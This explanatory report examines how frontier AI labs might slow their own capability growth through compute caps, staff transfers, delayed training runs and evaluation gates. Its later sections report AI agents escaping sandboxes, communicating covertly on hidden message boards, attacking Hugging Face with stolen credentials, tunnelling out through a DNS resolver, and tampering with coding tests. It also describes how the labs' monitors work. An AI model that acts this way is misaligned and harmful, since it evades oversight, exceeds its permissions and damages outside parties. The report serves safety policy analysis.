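# How a frontier AI lab can slow its own capability growth

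## What pacing means and where a lab's capability growth comes from

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A lab makes its next model more capable by buying chips, running experiments, using the results to train the model and, increasingly, giving parts of the research to its existing models. The lab makes these decisions itself, so it can also decide to go slower. Pacing means that a lab deliberately develops more capable models later than it could, without stopping altogether.

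The term "pacing" became common in 2026 through an open letter. More than 1,300 employees across the US frontier companies signed it, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation. The signatories wanted government support for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not specify a baseline for the slowdown. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, includes his comment. On Ball's reading, a lab can be pacing while its models improve faster every year, provided they would have improved faster still without the restraint. This makes pacing hard to observe, because the comparison is with how fast the models would have improved had the lab not held back.

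Fist and Khan make a more concrete proposal. A company would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, with a threshold for each. It would then move talent and compute from those activities to safety research, defences against misuse, and useful applications of existing models. A company could pace itself this way without shrinking.

### Halting, and holding back a release

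A halt sets the pace to zero. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for one in a 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whereas the employees asked only for the ability to slow down later. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the idea of one big pause is misleading because it suggests that the race will resume as before after a period of safety work. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with achievable standards that a developer must meet to proceed.

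A lab that delays a public release while its staff use the new model hardly slows its own capability growth, except perhaps through the revenue it gives up. People often confuse such delays with pacing, but a release date determines when outsiders can use a model, not necessarily when the company's own researchers can. Fist and Khan note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found three unreleased models at Anthropic, with training runs completed in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to the Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thezvi writes that the recent acceleration shows clearly only when the data include these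 internal models.

### The life of one model

To develop a model, researchers first try new training methods or data mixes on much smaller models and keep what works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). According to the paper, most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

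Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, which occupies a great many chips, often for months. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to scored results. RL and the other refinements after pretraining used to take comparatively little compute. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson said that fine-tuning often took less than 1% of the compute of the initial training. That figure is out of date, because labs have since put much more emphasis on RL. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, links the faster progress since 2024 to that shift and to the rise of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

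Evaluation is supposed to come next. The lab measures what the model can do and how it behaves, and may bring in outside testers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) names METR and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among those that tested Claude Fable 5.2 before release. In internal deployment, the lab's own staff and automated systems use the model. Release to customers comes last.

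These stages can overlap in practice. Evaluation can run during training, and staff may use a model while others are still testing it. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' code output marks "internal access" to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

### What the next model is made of

A lab's capability growth depends on four inputs. The most visible is compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which a lab has to divide between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for customers or its own staff). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year.

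Accumulated algorithms and data are harder to see than compute and about as important. Davidson guessed in 2023 that roughly half of the previous five years' progress had come from things other than compute. He cited an Epoch estimate that training algorithms had been getting 0.4 orders of magnitude more efficient each year, which means a lab could reach the same capability a year later with about two-fifths of the compute. Improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), add to these gains. A single one could improve performance in some domain more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally more than a twentyfold increase would. Many of them need neither large experiments nor a new training run.

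The remaining inputs are human researchers and AI systems doing research, and the division of work between them is changing. Anthropic says its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but still have large gaps in choosing which goals to pursue. Anthropic is describing its own product, but METR's outside investigation is broadly consistent with this. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, even though it accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of a near doubling in the speed at which Anthropic's models improved.

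How much each of these inputs matters depends on which ones are in short supply. In computing, Amdahl's law holds that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI did nine-tenths of a lab's work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only ten times faster. Anthropic reports that as its models wrote more code, human review of the code became a bottleneck, which is a mild case of this. Likewise, a lab that wants to slow down has to restrict an input it is short of, because taking away an input that is in surplus changes little.

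### The feedback loop

Unlike in most industries, the product of AI research is also an input, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Davidson's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after three papers it has found a way to run itself twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish them in two months, and progress has accelerated even though the problem got harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress has slowed. Progress slows when each doubling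 of efficiency takes more than twice the effort of the one before, and accelerates when it takes less than twice the effort.

Davidson looked for evidence in image recognition, where Epoch's analysis found that each doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the last. That is barely enough for progress to accelerate, and the data are noisy and come from a different kind of AI. He thought the strongest reason to doubt a runaway loop was the wait for large experiments, since extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot make a six-week experiment finish in a day. But he did not think this was decisive, because AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from the results.

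### Where the levers act

A lever here is a decision the company can make on its own that changes how fast its models become more capable. Capabilities work is the research, experimentation and training meant to make future models more capable, as opposed to safer or more secure. The four main levers act at different points in the sequence.

| Lever | What the lab decides | Stage | Input it restricts |
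|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | How much compute and how many staff capabilities work gets | Small experiments first, then training | Compute and human researchers |
| Training dates | When a large run starts or resumes | Pretraining and RL | Compute, for as long as the delay lasts |
| Internal use | Whether and when a new model may help with capabilities work | Internal deployment, and so the next model's experiments | AI systems doing research |
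| Evaluation gates | Which tests or safeguards must come before the next step | The passage from one stage to another | Whatever the next stage needs |

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 used the second lever, training dates. Restricting internal use is the most direct way to interrupt the feedback loop, because it keeps the newest model from working on its successor. The effect of evaluation gates depends almost entirely on where the lab puts them. A gate before further training can slow capability growth, but if the only gate comes just before public release, it controls the launch date while research can continue.

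### Two yardsticks

Estimating how much a lever slows a lab requires a measure of the lab's capability over time. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly for this because models soon score close to the maximum, and their scores are then too similar to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them, and gives each model the score that best fits its overall results. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch's data, which run to the summer of 2026, the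 best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, so comparing scores from before and after the change requires some care.

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined several test sets, ranging from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. A twelve-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people twelve hours. It does not mean that the model runs for twelve hours or can be relied on for that long.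 Anthropic puts Claude Opus 3's horizon at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6's at twelve hours two years later, and says the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months. Fist and Khan use the older doubling time of seven months.

The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, which is what Anthropic reports. A lab on this trend that delayed everything by three months would give up about 3.5 points.

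But neither measure is precise enough to detect a slip of that size in a single model. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, spans more than six points, or over five months of progress at the trend rate. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The headline trend in Epoch's index also follows the best released model from any company, so one lab could slow down markedly without changing the trend. And high scores do not guarantee useful work. When Epoch tried six models on its own real tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two at the top of its index.

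### Why a lab would want to go slower

The labs' stated reason for pacing is to give safety work time to keep up. Alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), security against theft and escape, and the monitoring of AI systems at work all take research and practice, and they can fall behind when each model arrives sooner than the last. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Carlsmith argues that developers fail if they lack the time at each stage to make the next stage's systems safe, and that handing the safety research to AI systems does not remove the problem, because those systems need time too.

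The main objection to a lab slowing down alone is that it hands the lead to less careful developers. Carlsmith's essay distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can exercise by itself, from collective restraint, in which several slow down through agreement or regulation. A lab acting individually can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety while staying in front, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Burning a lead gives the lab only as much time as its head start. Dropping out doesn't remove the danger from developers still racing, though the lab can keep publishing safety research that others use.

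A lab that uses any of the four levers restrains only itself unless its rivals use them too. Anthropic accepts that one lab could pause immediately, but argues that this would mostly change who is in front. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with a lead to protect has an obvious interest in arguing this, but the argument may still be right. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues instead that the situation has become dangerous enough that stopping alone is rational, and that one lab's stopping makes it easier for the next to follow. In August 2026 thezvi was not ready to agree, but was much less sure of that than two weeks earlier.

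## Giving capabilities work less compute and fewer staff

The most direct way for a lab to slow down is to move chips and people from capabilities work to something else. How much this slows the lab depends first on how many chips and people work on capabilities now, and companies publish little about that.

### Where the compute goes

A lab has to divide its compute among training, experiments, inference and safety work, which ranges from alignment experiments to monitoring the lab's own agents. The best public estimates of the split come from Epoch AI, which bases them largely on press reports about labs' spending.

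Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the research cost spread over several years. Inference was a little under a third of the total. By 2025 the split between inference and research and development (R&D) was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of about $4.5 billion. Epoch AI treats the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference, which gives a split of about 60% R&D to 40% inference.

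These R&D shares are upper limits on the share of compute that goes to capabilities work, because Epoch has no separate category for safety research. The figures don't show whether safety gets 2% of the compute or 20%.

The training runs that produce released models use only a small share of a lab's R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that the share was about 12% at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share is similar, and most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. A cap on only the final runs would therefore miss most of the compute that makes the next model better.

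It is also not always clear what counts as a lab's own compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the inference behind those sales is roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. A developer may not control the chips used for such sales, and so may be unable to switch them to research. If it counted them towards a minimum amount of compute it had promised to customers, that part of the promise would take no compute away from research.

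A falling R&D share is no evidence of pacing either. OpenAI's share fell from about two-thirds to about half between 2024 and 2025, but its spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, so its spending on R&D compute roughly doubled. Customer demand can also lower the share without any decision to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because use of its Astra model was straining capacity.

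### Caps and floors

A lab can limit the compute used for capabilities work in several ways. It can cap the share of its compute that goes to this work, say at 30%. It can cap the absolute amount, say at the processing power of 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. Or it can reserve a minimum for other uses, such as serving customers or safety research, which limits what is left for capabilities work.

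*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities work, including training, experiments and the company's own use of AI in research. The percentages are examples. The group wrote the scheme for the US government to impose, with auditors inside the companies, but thinks voluntary pacing may be feasible too.

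Either floor would suffice on its own if a lab set it high enough. With a customer floor of 100%, the lab could do no frontier training, and any chips its customers did not need would stand idle. Its progress would still not stop completely, because it could generate training data to use once the restriction ended, and its human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

The customer floor also has a less obvious loophole. An outside company could use the lab's model to generate training data or attempt reinforcement learning tasks, then sell the graded results back to the lab. That compute would count as customer inference even though it helped train the next model. The lab could get a similar benefit by training on records of what its customers do. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data,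 which would be a real sacrifice.

For a lab acting alone, this is probably the cheapest form of restraint in the short run. To raise customers' share of compute to 70% from its 2025 level, OpenAI would have to move about a fifth of its compute out of R&D, and Anthropic about three-tenths. People want what both labs would be selling, and the subscription freeze suggests that OpenAI, at least, could have found customers for the extra capacity. But the revenue also pays for more chips, which affects how long a percentage cap keeps research down.

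Instead of compute caps, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours regulation that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). AI Futures Project has a related reservation about its own scheme, which is that a fixed percentage provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is less valuable. A compute cap is easier to state and measure than a judgement about risk, but it slows safe advances as much as dangerous ones.

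### How much a cut slows the lab

A simple research function gives a sense of the size of the effect:

pace = compute^a × labour^(1−a)

Here "compute" means the compute given to capabilities work, "labour" means the research effort, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pace depends on compute. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. If *a* is 0.5, cutting compute by 1% slows the pace by about 0.5%.

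If a hypothetical lab cuts the capabilities share of its compute from 60% to 30% and keeps the same research staff on the work, its compute for capabilities work halves. With *a* at 0.5, the lab keeps 71% of its pace, because the square root of one-half is about 0.71. It would keep 81% if *a* were 0.3 and 62% if *a* were 0.7. Moving a tenth of the researchers away as well would lower the 71% to 67%. The 60% starting share is close to Anthropic's R&D share in 2025, but the 0.5 is assumed rather than measured.

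If the lab's total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, it doubles in about 10.5 months. Capabilities work then has as much compute with 30% of the total as it had with 60% just before the cut, even though the lab has never exceeded its cap.

The cap still slows the lab, because its researchers have half the compute they would otherwise have had at every point. In this model, that keeps research at 71% of its uncapped pace for as long as the cap lasts. Research still gets faster over time, but as if every shipment of chips arrived 10.5 months late.

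An absolute cap tightens as the lab grows. If the same lab froze capabilities work at half of its original compute, the work would run at about 48% of the uncapped pace after one year and 32% after two. A percentage cap is therefore much weaker at keeping capability growth near a fixed speed.

The 2.2-fold figure is old. Epoch AI derived it from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch expected growth to slow soon after, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model. But its newer estimates show OpenAI's processing power quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives industry-wide growth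 of 2.6-fold in a year.

| Growth per year | What grew at that rate | Months until a halved share equals the old amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | OpenAI's compute spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 10.5 |
| 2.6-fold | Compute capacity across the industry, as of November 2026 | 8.7 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's electrical capacity, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 7.6 |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's processing power over the same two years | 6 |

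At the fastest of these rates, a lab that halved the share of its compute going to capabilities work would have to halve that share again every six months to keep the amount of compute for that work constant.

The last two rows differ because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's electrical capacity grew about 9.5-fold and its processing power about 17-fold. An absolute cap in megawatts would have let the processing power available for capabilities work rise by almost 80% in those two years. A cap in dollars would also let processing power rise as chips got cheaper. A cap in operations per second avoids this, but better algorithms would still get more out of the same operations.

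### When compute and labour cannot replace each other

Under the research function above, a lab can partly make up for lost compute with more thought. Some of this is surely possible, since researchers with fewer chips might design smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and learn more from each. But if researchers can find out whether a method works at scale only by running it at scale, extra thought will not help, and whichever input is scarcer will limit the pace of research.

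The same two cuts then have very different results. The table compares them, again for an illustrative lab that starts with 60% of its compute on capabilities work and does not change its staffing. The second cut lowers that share to 5%, as in the AI Futures Project's scheme.

| Assumption | Pace left after a cut to 30% | Pace left after a cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and labour partly replace each other (*a* = 0.5) | 71% | 29% |
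| They cannot, and compute is the scarce input | 50% | 8% |
| They cannot, labour is scarce, and half the compute is spare | 100% | 17% |

In the last case, halving the compute removes only spare chips, so it doesn't slow the lab. Moving a tenth of the researchers to other work would slow it by a tenth. In the middle row, cutting compute would slow the lab, but moving staff alone would have no effect until so many had moved that people became the scarce input.

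Outsiders can't easily tell which row fits a real lab. The Pro freeze is a sign that OpenAI is short of compute, although a company can be short of chips for customers while its researchers have plenty. A lab that is unsure whether compute or staff is its bottleneck would do better to cut both.

AI systems that do research count as labour but run on chips, so cutting compute can also cut labour. If people do all the research, halving compute leaves labour unchanged, and the pace falls to 71%. If AI systems did all of it, and ran on the same capabilities budget, halving compute would also halve labour, and the pace would fall to 50%. A compute cap should therefore become more effective as a lab automates its research, while transferring human staff should matter less.

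That holds only if the cap includes the compute the lab's own agents use. Otherwise, a lab could record the work of a thousand coding agents as "inference" and stay within its limit while those agents built the next model. The 70% floor prevents this because it counts only external use.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety work set a minimum amount, and it went badly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over those four years.

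In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that it never came close to getting the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, some of whom said the company had never made clear how to calculate the 20%.

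Even if OpenAI had delivered the full 20%, safety work would have received a small share of its later compute, because the pledge covered only compute "secured to date". Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount is just over 1% of the later total. This comparison is rough, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a lab grows, which makes a cap on capabilities work stricter but soon leaves a floor under safety work with little effect. A lab that wanted both limits to last would therefore set the cap as an amount and the floor as a percentage.

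### What the labs moved in 2026

OpenAI's largest published reallocation of compute in 2026 went to monitoring. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of its Sol model. It later began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute.

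OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, not of all its compute, with wide variation between workloads. Each unit of monitored inference needs about 0.2 additional units for monitoring, so a lab with a fixed compute budget could do about 83% as much monitored work as before. If all its capabilities compute were monitored inference, the illustrative function would put the pace at 91% of its former level. The requirement does not cover pretraining or experiments without tools, so the true effect is presumably smaller. Like a percentage cap, the overhead reduces monitored work by the same proportion however many chips the lab adds.

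The security overhaul also left many research workloads involving Astra on hold in August 2026 until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which gave safety research priority for a while without any formal cap. The company said meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no measure of the delay.

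OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and assigned the engineers to secure its systems, according to Business Today. This has limited relevance to pacing. If those engineers would otherwise have been building products or keeping services running, their absence delayed capabilities work only indirectly. The same applies to the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic began moving to security work in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

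Anthropic's later transfers come closer to shifting staff away from capabilities work. By November 2026 it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, which make models more capable and efficient. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Moving the senior leaders may matter more than their number suggests, because AI systems are still weakest at choosing which research to pursue.

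How much this slows Anthropic depends on how many people stayed on capabilities work, a number the announcement didn't include. If the transfers removed a tenth of the capabilities staff, progress would slow by about 5% under the illustrative function, or by 10% if labour were the bottleneck. Both are small compared with the near doubling in the speed of model improvement that METR found at Anthropic and attributed mostly to AI. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale R&D also continued.

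None of these moves binds the companies for long. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune after the earlier slowdowns that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to set up serious preventative controls. Staff who spend three months on security and then return to their old teams make the company safer, but they delay capabilities work by at most three months of their own effort.

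### Telling safety work from capabilities work

All of this assumes that a lab can tell capabilities work from other work. Sometimes that is easy. Fixing a security hole in the network that protects a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) does little to make the next model smarter, while testing a new architecture to get better results from the same compute is capabilities work. Much research falls between these two examples and is harder to classify.

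Reducing reward hacking, for example, can also make a model more capable. Alignment researchers worry about models that learn to pass coding tests by tampering with them. If they fix the tests so that cheating no longer works, the model has to learn to write working code, which makes it a better programmer. OpenAI lists reducing such behaviour among its alignment work. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pretraining data for alignment. Anthropic's staff transfers support that kind of work. Better environments and cleaner data are also standard ways to make a model more capable, so Anthropic can move a researcher from the RL team to alignment and still get part of the capability gain in its next model.

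A lab can label capabilities work as safety work without acting in bad faith, because one experiment can serve both purposes and the researchers may not know in advance which result will matter more. But a lab with a safety quota also has a reason to count doubtful projects as safety work, and an outsider knows much less about those projects than the people who run them. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to draw the line.

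It proposes to solve this without defining which research counts as safety. Each company would publish everything it did with its safety compute, including code and results, with agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. The group would start with a minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules seemed to work.

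This looks sound against deliberate relabelling, because a lab with a valuable new training method is unlikely to develop it where rivals could read the code. It is less convincing for mixed research, where the lab might accept that competitors learn something as long as its own models improve. The exceptions weaken it further. If a lab may withhold its architecture, it can publish a result that is useful mainly to someone who knows that architecture. A large lab with spare chips can also put a finding to use sooner than a small one that reads about it on the same day.

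Publication can also make the safety research worse. Researchers who must publish their code will be reluctant to work with the lab's production systems, since the code would reveal the lab's algorithms, and findings from a simplified stand-in may not apply to those systems. AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and would let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. Publishing some results also creates security risks. For example, a full description of a monitoring system could help an attacker get around it.

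Under this remedy, the auditors would have to make sure that any capabilities progress made on safety compute became public. This removes the lab's private advantage, but it also gives the progress to every other developer, including those that have not slowed down. If only one lab followed the rule, it could hold itself back relative to its rivals while helping the frontier advance.

How much this matters depends on how much safety research advances capabilities. In its projections, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% spent on capabilities would. That raises the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. In the illustrative function, cutting the capabilities share from 60% to 5% would then leave progress at 41% of its original pace instead of 29%.

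The group also describes a version without publication, in which auditors check that the compute goes to safety research, estimate how much the lab's models would gain from any capabilities insights, and adjust the floor to match. That protects the lab's secrets but requires the judgements that publication was meant to avoid. The original scheme also has a simpler option, which lets a company meet its floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Researchers there would lack some of the access that staff have, but the lab could not use the donated chips to train its next model.

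## Delaying training runs

A lab can also delay a training run without changing its budget or staff. OpenAI did this twice in 2026, both times after its agents had broken out of restricted environments, and Anthropic did it once without an incident prompting it. The delays ranged from 11 days to at least six weeks.

### What a lab can postpone

Pretraining is the largest stage of a model's development that a lab can postpone. Starting it later delays the model's RL, testing, internal use and release, which all build on the pretrained model. The lab can still use RL to improve models it has already pretrained.

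A very large pretraining run also occupies chips that the lab could use elsewhere. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* uses his figures to show that if OpenAI had scaled up pretraining for GPT-5 as much as it did for earlier GPT models, the run would have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months. A lab that postpones a run of that size frees half its chips for the length of the delay, and it may well use them for other capabilities work.

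Delaying a large RL run holds up one existing model and any research that the finished model would have helped with. RL is also the stage when a model runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage before training ends. OpenAI counted its frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work for this reason, and both of its pauses centred on them.

When a lab postpones small experiments, its researchers take longer to find the methods that its next several models would have used. This effect is less obvious because no particular model arrives late as a direct result.

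In each case, the delay slows the lab only if everything else was ready for the run. If the data centre for a run will not open until January, moving the planned start from November to January does not slow the lab. Only the company knows whether a run could have started sooner.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they found flaws in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

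Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 July they used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials there. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the message board and 700 of them took part in the attack.

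OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

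On 20 July OpenAI shut down its container service, which provides the isolated environments that models use during training, and then restored it with heavy restrictions. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused for two weeks the RL training of its latest models intended for deployment.

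Other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even RL on Astra did not stop completely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts Astra-class RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August, although most of that compute went to testing the new safety and security measures.

The same document has unusually good data on where compute goes when a lab restricts its use. On 7 August OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra again because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class RL fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to RL on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class RL had been using about a quarter of the chips in these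 workloads, and that the total number of chips in use fell by only about 2%.

The restriction probably had some effect even though the chips kept working, because the researchers had presumably put Astra on them expecting to learn more from it than from an older model. But methods they develop on an older model may work on Astra later, so capabilities work as a whole probably slowed by much less than Astra's own compute fell.

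OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. In the meantime, it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved, check the new safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

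That was 39 days after the container shutdown, but the run may have been delayed for less time. OpenAI did not say when the run would otherwise have started, or whether it had already begun. In August the company called the run "planned", and in September it said it had "restarted" it. The conditions for going ahead were general, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them.

There is also no public figure for the cost. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is about 0.03% of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. The estimate leaves out lost research time, which was presumably the main expense.

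### The eleven-day pause in September

OpenAI's next pause followed a much smaller breach. On 20 September an agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. After its searches turned up nothing useful, it discovered that the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up websites' network addresses, could reach the public internet. It used the resolver to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes the company's account, reports that after the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

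OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It also said it would never resume training the model involved.

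This wording doesn't make clear whether pretraining stopped too. "With tool-use" may describe only the inference, or both the inference and the training. If it describes both, pretraining could have continued, because it does not involve tools.

The conditions for restarting were more specific than in August. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. They found badly configured internal services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed what they found, and that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

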